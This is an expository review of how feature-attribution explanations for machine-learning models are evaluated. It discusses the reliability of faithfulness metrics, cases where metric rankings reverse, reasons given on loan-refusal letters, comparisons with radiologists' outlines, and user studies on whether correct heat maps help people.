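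Tomsett and colleagues argue that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be valid. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of their checks, takes the same view. But images aren't quite like raters, because even a perfect metric would rank two methods differently from image to image if one did better on large objects and the other on fine textures. A low alpha still shows that the average ranking is a poor guide to which method will do best on a new image.

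Tomsett and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods changed with the order of removal, which is harder to excuse. When they removed the highest-scored pixels first, gradient times input or a version of SHAP ranked first, depending on what replaced the removed pixels. When they removed the lowest-scored pixels first, gradient times input ranked last, and the edge detector, which ignores the model, was among the best. They traced part of this to the test. "Lowest" meant most negative, so the test began by removing evidence against the class, which should raise the network's output. But the network's confidence was already over 99 per cent on 59 per cent of the images, leaving its output almost no room to rise. On images with confidence of at most 80 per cent, the methods with signed scores did better than random.

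The metrics also correlated poorly with one another across images. The correlation between the single-pixel metric and highest-first removal ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for gradients. Highest-first and lowest-first removal had correlations of up to 0.77, but a large drop in output is good in highest-first removal and bad in lowest-first. These seem to be correlations of the raw drops, and if so, they probably arise because some images are easy to disrupt whatever is removed. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network, so they present their results as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable.

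Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 methods and eight image datasets. Most pairs of metrics again had low correlations. On ImageNet, versions of the same metric with different fills had much higher correlations, from 0.54 to 0.92, so the choice of metric mattered more there than the choice of fill. Results also varied by dataset. Deep SHAP scored higher than DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of ImageNet photographs by most metrics, but lower on most handwritten digits by almost all of them. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, likewise found that explanation quality across 32 tabular datasets depended mainly on the data and was not always related to how well the model predicted.

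For a new application, Gevaert and colleagues advise running a small pilot study and keeping metrics that have a high alpha and low correlations with each other. This filters out noisy and redundant metrics, but not biased ones. A metric that only measured how smooth a map is could rank the methods identically on every photograph and so have an alpha of 1.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a tool for rating metrics, and the same limit applies to it. The reliability ratings for the revised randomization tests came from MetaQuantus, and they also measure only consistency.

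Testing a metric on a case with a known answer is more informative. In *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), Li, Zhang and colleagues did this for tests that retrain the network. They removed 70 per cent of the pixels from CIFAR-10 images in two ways. Both destroyed the centre, where the object is, but one also altered a small region at the edge whose position depended on the class. Retrained networks reached an accuracy of 0.66 without this clue and 0.88 with it. Rong and colleagues found the same kind of leak in the shape of the mask.

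Recent comparisons still find poor agreement among metrics. In *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, one metric correlated with other faithfulness metrics at about 0.5 to 0.65, while two metrics did not correlate with the rest. Those two also showed no statistically significant differences between the attribution methods, so noise may explain their disagreement. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where they conflict.

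### Tests across equally accurate models

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) adapts a technique that programmers use when they don't know a program's correct output, which is to check relations that should hold between outputs. For instance, shifting the feature with the highest attribution should change the prediction more than shifting the feature with the lowest attribution by the same amount.

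They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, house prices and wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15 per cent of the best. This left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. The table shows how often SHAP and LIME violated each relation, in per cent.

| Relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature moves the prediction more than the bottom one | 6 | 6 | 26 | 20 |
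| Models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Models with different top features are each more sensitive to their own | 76 | 72 | 66 | – |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51 | 33 | 70 | 69 |

The dash marks a relation that almost never applied, because LIME gave nearly all the wine models the same top feature. Where models did have different top features, the relation failed about as often as expected by chance, which is 75 per cent of the time if the two halves of the condition are independent and each holds half the time. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between the explanations of equally good models often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

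The finding covers few cases, since only 10 to 12 per cent of pairs had different top features under SHAP. All the housing models also used gradient boosting, so the test provides little evidence about the disagreement between model types that earlier work found.

More importantly, the relations use sensitivity to a fixed shift as the target. Suppose the standard deviation is 30 thousand for income and 10 thousand for debt. Under the lender's original formula, shifting income by one standard deviation moves the score by 1.2, and shifting debt by one standard deviation moves it by 1.0. The refused applicant's Shapley values are exactly correct, but they rank debt first and income last, so they violate the relation in the table's first row. Spieker and colleagues say that a violation calls for further analysis and isn't necessarily a failure of the method.

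### A reversal in three features

The experiments don't show whether better measurement would make the metrics agree. A model with three features shows that it would not always do so. Suppose the model's output depends on which features are present, as follows.

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| A | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.6 |

One explanation of the full input consists of A alone, and another of C alone. Keeping only A doesn't change the model's output ($0.9 - 0.9 = 0$), while keeping only C lowers it by $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so A scores better on sufficiency. Removing A leaves B and C and doesn't change the output, while removing C leaves A and B and lowers it by $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$, so C scores better on comprehensiveness.

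These numbers are exact. A would have been enough on its own, and the output depends on C in a way that it doesn't depend on A. Averaging the two rankings would produce a tie, which would show neither of these differences.

This model is a little odd, because adding B to A lowers the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which adding a feature never lowers the output. The model has four features, and its output for the full input is 20. The paper compares three attributions. It uses the two highest-scored features of each to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and single-feature removals to measure infidelity.

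| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower) | Comprehensiveness drop (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different method scores best on each metric. Such examples prove that rankings can reverse between metrics, but only experiments like Tomsett and colleagues' can show how often they do.

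### Three choices in every metric

Shanklin and colleagues explain the reversals by taking the metrics apart. Let $e$ be an explanation of the model's score $s$ at input $x$. They write its faithfulness as

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu} \big[ \ell(\omega; s) \big].$$

Here $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, $\ell$ defines which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number. They rebuilt eight metrics in this form, and each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original metric does. Six are shown here.

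| Metric | Inputs to compare | What counts in favour | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | Scores predict the change in output | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced | Higher total scores go with larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | A large drop | One comparison |
| AOPC | Top features removed step by step | A large drop | Average |
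| Sufficiency | Only named features kept | A small drop | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored step by step | A high output | Average |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for instance, give higher scores for the same model response but compare different inputs. The scheme leaves out ROAR, which changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model accurately, but a list of features can be read as different claims about the model. Listing feature A could mean that A was enough to produce the output, or that the output would fall without A. The list can't be checked for accuracy until someone specifies which is meant. Shanklin and colleagues hold that this choice must be based on the explanation's purpose and setting.

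Shanklin and colleagues contrast this view with two others, that researchers hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, and that researchers agree on the target but measure it with different errors. They reject the second partly because their formulas reproduce each metric exactly, from which they infer that the metrics define different quantities. Exact formulas alone don't establish that the metrics have different targets. A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column and an electronic one measures resistance, yet both indicate temperature. They count as measurements of the same thing because physicists can define temperature independently of either. The argument works for faithfulness metrics only as long as nobody has supplied a comparable definition of faithfulness.

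Shanklin and colleagues' case against rival ideas of faithfulness also follows partly from their scheme, which admits only metrics based on the model's outputs. They mention a deeper disagreement, with people who think an explanation must match the model's internal computation, but no metric based on that view could appear in their table. They limit their conclusion to the kind of metric they studied.

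### Error, different questions, or no fact

Disagreement about attributions can mean that someone measured badly, that people are answering different legitimate questions, or that there is no correct answer.

Some of the disagreement comes from measurement error and should shrink as procedures improve. Kernel SHAP may give different results with 25 samples than with 25,000, and the trouble Tomsett and colleagues had with confident images came from the design of a test. But Krishna and colleagues checked that their sampling methods had converged, or used far more samples than usual, and the methods still disagreed. Methods also disagree on the three-feature model, where there is no measurement error to reduce.

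If the methods measure different things, their disagreement should persist under exact calculation and should fall between methods that measure different things. Both predictions hold. The slope methods agree with each other, the methods that divide the output agree with each other, and the guarantor rule's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 each measured something different. Li and colleagues likewise split faithfulness into soundness, whether the features given credit are predictive, and completeness, whether all the predictive features get credit. (Completeness in this sense is unrelated to scores adding up.) An attribution that names only one of two interchangeable guarantors is sound but incomplete.

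The sceptical reading has support too. Shanklin and colleagues cite researchers who doubt whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules. In the three-feature model, the question of whether A or C is more important has no answer, and it was unclear what question LIME's 0.27 for a guarantor answered. But this scepticism applies to the unqualified word "important". The question of whether A alone would have been enough does have an answer, which can be found from the model.

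The second reading therefore fits most of the evidence, but people who disagree must be able to write down the question each score answers, including the comparison it uses. If two conflicting scores answer the same question, at least one of them is wrong. If someone can't write down the question their score answers, the sceptic is right about that score.

### Reasons on a refusal letter

US law requires a lender that refuses an application to state its "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A 2026 revision of the wider regulation left the requirement in place. Shanklin and colleagues use this requirement to test how far a real setting can determine what counts as a faithful explanation.

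Shanklin and colleagues use the example of a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later sought to patent. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Baseline Shapley divides the difference in score among the factors, and the letter to the applicant names those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for letters of a fixed length, this is equivalent to preferring the letter whose named factors correlate best with the drops in default risk when groups of factors are set to their reference values. The correlation uses Kernel SHAP's weights.

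The setting does help with the choice of reference. The letter explains why the lender refused this person instead of approving them, and it should show where the application fell short. Both points favour a reference near the approval threshold. One of the regulation's examples also supports this choice, since it compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

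Being near the threshold isn't enough to determine the reasons, however. Take the lender's original formula and two reference applicants who each score 0.1, just above the threshold:

| Reference applicant | Income | Debt | Late payments | Largest reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income, higher debt | 60 | 18 | 1 | Late payments (−0.5) |
| Lower income, lower debt | 40 | 10 | 1 | Debt (−1.0) |

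If a letter had room for only one reason, that reason would be late payments in one case and debt in the other. Averaging over everyone who narrowly passed, as in the regulation's example, would at least give a single reference profile.

The setting helps less when factors act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4 only when both are present. Past delinquency raises them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley gives 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a letter giving two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor listed in the letter. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check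 it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it would assign no blame to either of two bad factors if either alone was enough for a penalty, as with the two guarantors. The regulation requires the lender to give the principal reasons but not to say how much each contributed, and it prescribes no single method for selecting them. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which rule to use, what response to reward, and how to combine the comparisons.

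Appealing to context also leaves the lender to choose whenever the context allows more than one option, and the lender may prefer reasons that are hard to contest. Shanklin and colleagues propose that lenders publish the three choices behind an evaluation and justify each one. An applicant or regulator could then dispute the choice of reference, which is difficult when the letter contains only the reasons.

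## Evidence from human users and from practice

People help evaluate attributions in three roles. Experts supply the right answer, for instance by outlining the tumour that a heat map should cover. Judges say whether they find the finished maps convincing. Users get a task, such as predicting a model's output, and experimenters measure whether attributions help them do it.

Outlines and judgments mostly record what people believe about the input, so evaluating attributions against them can favour the wrong method. Suppose a network detects cancer from the tumour in 70 per cent of X-rays and from a time stamp in the rest. One attribution method always highlights whatever the network used, while another highlights anything that looks like a tumour, regardless of what the network used. The accurate method would match a radiologist's outlines in only 70 per cent of the X-rays, and the other method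 would match them in all of them.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls judging attributions by human knowledge the pitfall of plausibility. What people know about a picture is independent of the model, so a faithful attribution scores well only when the model happens to reason as people do. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of the field, reports the related criticism that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" evaluates the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness.

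### Radiologists' outlines as the right answer

The best-known comparison of this kind is a 2022 study by Saporta and colleagues of heat maps for chest X-rays. Ridley describes its design in *Solving the 'black box'*. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined ten kinds of finding, including lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely two groups of experts agree. The researchers then compared both sets of outlines with heat maps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion, on three types of convolutional network.

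All seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM came closest. On average, the heat maps' overlap with the reference outlines was 24 per cent lower than the human benchmark.

That shortfall has several possible causes, and the comparison can't separate them. The maps may misdescribe the networks. The networks may rely on something outside the outlines, in which case even a correct map wouldn't match the outlines. The maps may also be too coarse. On a grid with cells of 16 by 16 pixels, a lesion of 8 by 8 pixels fills a quarter of one cell, so a map that marks exactly the right cell has an overlap of only 0.25 (the shared area divided by the combined area). Ridley reports that the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and complicated shapes, as expected from a coarse grid. Grad-CAM also matched the outlines better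 when the network was more confident, which suggests that some of the shortfall comes from the networks.

The study shows that a doctor who wants to know where the disease is would do better to ask another radiologist than to consult one of these maps. But *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, a Harvard Medical School statement about the study, gives heat maps a second purpose, which is to let a physician see when a model is focusing on irrelevant spots. A map that correctly showed such a focus would score badly against the outlines.

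Researchers still use the outlines, which Saporta and colleagues released as a dataset. *MedicalPatchNet* treats them as ground truth when it compares a self-explaining network with Grad-CAM and two similar methods. The networks learn from 223,414 X-rays whose labels name the findings but not their locations, so nothing in training forces a network to use the outlined area. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, sensibly classes metrics that check where a map highlights under plausibility. The exception is a check against a planted feature that the model demonstrably uses.

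### Ratings and preferences

Asking people to judge maps has the same weakness, and the standard is usually vaguer. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) showed participants maps from three versions of an image network. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), and the third combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network.

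| Network | Sufficiency rating | Trust rating | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The differences between the three were highly significant. One participant praised the smoothed maps because they matched the object better, and participants often called the maps from ordinary training too noisy. But the maps come from three different networks. If the ordinary network responds to scattered pixels, a noisy map of it is correct, and nobody could tell that by looking at the map. The ratings are good evidence that smoothing makes maps easier to read, but no evidence of which map is most faithful to its own network.

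In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants first marked the parts of a painting they considered relevant to a label such as "convex mirror" or "Virgin Mary", then ranked seven heat maps for the same label. The study explicitly aims to measure agreement with human perception. Its rankings don't show which method best describes the model, because the model might recognize the Virgin Mary by a blue robe while most participants mark her face.

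Agreement with one human answer is a crude measure even of plausibility. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which concerns the explanations that language models write of their own outputs, objects that such comparisons ignore the judges' expertise and that several different explanations can be valid. The objection about expertise also applies to heat maps. Physicians can judge whether a highlighted area is medically sensible, as they did for Grad-CAM maps of scoliosis and thickened lung linings in *Quantitative evaluation model of variable diagnosis for chest X-ray images*, but their medical training doesn't help them judge whether the network used that area.

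Plausibility may still matter. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) considers it a prerequisite for intelligibility, since people struggle to make sense of an explanation that conflicts with their intuitions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision was right, and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. Unlike a confusing attribution map, a plausible but unfaithful explanation can convince people that a model follows reasoning it doesn't follow, a danger that *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) also describes.

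### Predicting a model from its attributions

Measuring performance avoids the problem if the task depends on what the model does. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether more correct attributions help people predict a model. They showed 40 curves to each of 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree. Each curve wandered randomly over 200 points, with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide added at a random place. The added peak or valley was hard to spot because the random curve already had others about as large.

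A heat map over the curve indicated which part had determined the AI's decision. Baer and colleagues slid the highlighted region sideways to vary its overlap with the true one from 100 per cent down to 55. Each participant saw only one level of overlap. For the first 20 curves, participants learned the AI's answer after making their own prediction. For the next 20 they got no feedback, and the main result was their accuracy on these curves, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

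| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Could name the pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Participants were significantly less accurate at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100 per cent. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from a 0.148 drop in accuracy to a small rise. At 70 per cent, the map covered about 21 of the 30 relevant points, but nobody in that group answered more than three quarters of the questions correctly.

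Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold, because accuracy hardly fell between the 70 and 55 per cent levels and they could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more.

Ruling out that drop of 0.10 is weak evidence for a threshold, however. The group at 70 per cent overlap was only 0.044 above guessing, so it could not fall by 0.10 unless the maps actively misled people, and almost any result would have ruled out such a drop. The means fit a steady decline that stops at chance about as well as they fit a threshold.

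Correct attributions were also not enough for most participants to predict well. With a perfect map, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and most of the others stayed near chance. The map showed where to look, but participants still had to work out that peaks meant one class and valleys the other. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one, and two named none.

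Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. At 55 per cent overlap, where accuracy was close to chance, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent at full overlap. Below full overlap, the correlation between ratings and accuracy was mostly near zero. This is a further reason to distrust studies that only ask people how good an explanation seems.

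The experiment achieved its precision by not using a real model. The "AI" always gave the true class, so a map that was right about the AI was also right about the data, and the study can't show what happens when a map is right about only one of them. Every participant saw a map, so the study also can't show whether a map with 70 per cent overlap is worse than none. Real attribution methods also make errors other than shifting one region sideways.

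Earlier studies used real methods but had less control. Baer and colleagues describe work by Colin and colleagues, who found no clear link on image tasks between correctness metrics and people's ability to predict a model's behavior, and found a negative link on some datasets. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between such metrics and how well people and a model classified images together. The methods in these studies also differed in how sparse and complicated their maps were, and people can often recognize the object without any map. *CoAX* (2026), which studies how people read LIME and SHAP scores, used tables about wine, forest cover and income partly to limit the influence of prior knowledge.

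### Finding cues that nobody suspects

Debugging is a harder test, because the developer doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the added cue if putting it in other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

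When the researchers knew about the tag and explained images that contained it, gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their maps had a structural similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a map that marked only the tag. But maps from normal networks also resembled the tag-only map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, gradient maps scored higher for the normal network (0.76) than for the network that relied on the tag (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a network used it when it didn't.

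Whether these false alarms are errors depends on the target. The tag rarely changes a normal network's decision, but it may still change the score slightly, and a gradient reflects small changes. The developer's question is about decisions, so the maps are misleading either way.

On images without the tag, the maps gave little sign of a problem, because a local attribution can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise explaining inputs that contain the suspected cue, for the class it goes with, but this requires already suspecting a particular cue. With the blurred background, the methods struggled even when the researchers knew what to look for.

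They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some were warned about possible spurious cues. For a network that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not people had been warned. The SmoothGrad result was statistically significant only among people who hadn't been warned. Because 3 is the middle of the scale, SmoothGrad seems to have made people less confident without leading them to reject the network. The median was 2 only among people who were warned and saw TCAV, a method that tests a concept the user names.

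*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from networks with and without a cue, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. The two findings are compatible, because a measurable difference between the two sets of maps shows that the maps contain information about the cue, but a developer who has only the faulty network has no second set for comparison.

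### What researchers and practitioners report

Few papers test attributions on people. In *Position*, Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The model classed 11 per cent as including a user study, 77 per cent as proposing a new method, 56 per cent as claiming to test faithfulness, and 11 per cent as formally defining their goal.

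The broad pattern is probably right, but the smaller percentages are unreliable. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88 per cent). With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. If the language model wrongly answered yes for 12 per cent of the papers without a definition, those errors alone would produce a figure of about 11 per cent. The model also recorded what papers claim, so the 56 per cent includes tests with all the faults of removal and randomization. Only 18 per cent of the papers were mainly about feature attribution, and the survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

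Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 24 of whom had used feature attribution. Fifteen (44.1 per cent) said they hadn't known how to check the quality of the explanations. Yet 26 (76.5 per cent) said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, so at least seven people gave both answers.

Their checks help explain how this is possible. Most commonly, they compared explanations with expert knowledge (44.1 per cent), which tests plausibility. Another 35.3 per cent used a quantitative metric, and 11.8 per cent ran a user study. Five people had not checked the explanations but assumed they were correct because they matched their expectations.

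Even if the 34 respondents were a random sample, the 44.1 per cent would be consistent with a population figure anywhere from about 29 to 61 per cent. They weren't a random sample, and 70.6 per cent of them worked in academia, so the survey is weak evidence about industry. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more likely to reply. "Helped" was the respondents' own assessment, and such assessments were a poor guide to performance in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

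### Can usefulness stand in for correctness?

One answer is that people wanted useful explanations in the first place. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* cites researchers who think an approximate explanation can give particular users enough understanding for a particular task. Moshkovitz and colleagues want studies to measure whether explanations improve performance on a stated task, instead of whether people find them plausible or satisfying. They accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only needs to know whether to rely on an output. A task also provides a clear measure of success, which attribution research lacks.

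An attribution can also be useful for reasons unrelated to its content. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 80 per cent of X-rays and a model is right about 90 per cent. If a heat map persuades the doctor to accept every output, accuracy rises to 90 per cent, and it would rise just as much if the map came from a different network. At a hospital where the model was right only 70 per cent of the time, the same map would lower the doctor's accuracy to 70 per cent. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not the AI was correct. Their own results also show that a map can be correct without being useful, since more than half of the people who saw a perfectly correct map got little use from it.

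An attribution can be useful enough without being correct when the user can check the conclusion another way. A developer who sees a hospital tag highlighted in an attribution map can erase the tag and rerun the model, after which it no longer matters whether the map was right. Someone who receives only a letter listing the reasons their loan was refused has no such check, and a wrong reason could lead them to pay off the wrong debt.
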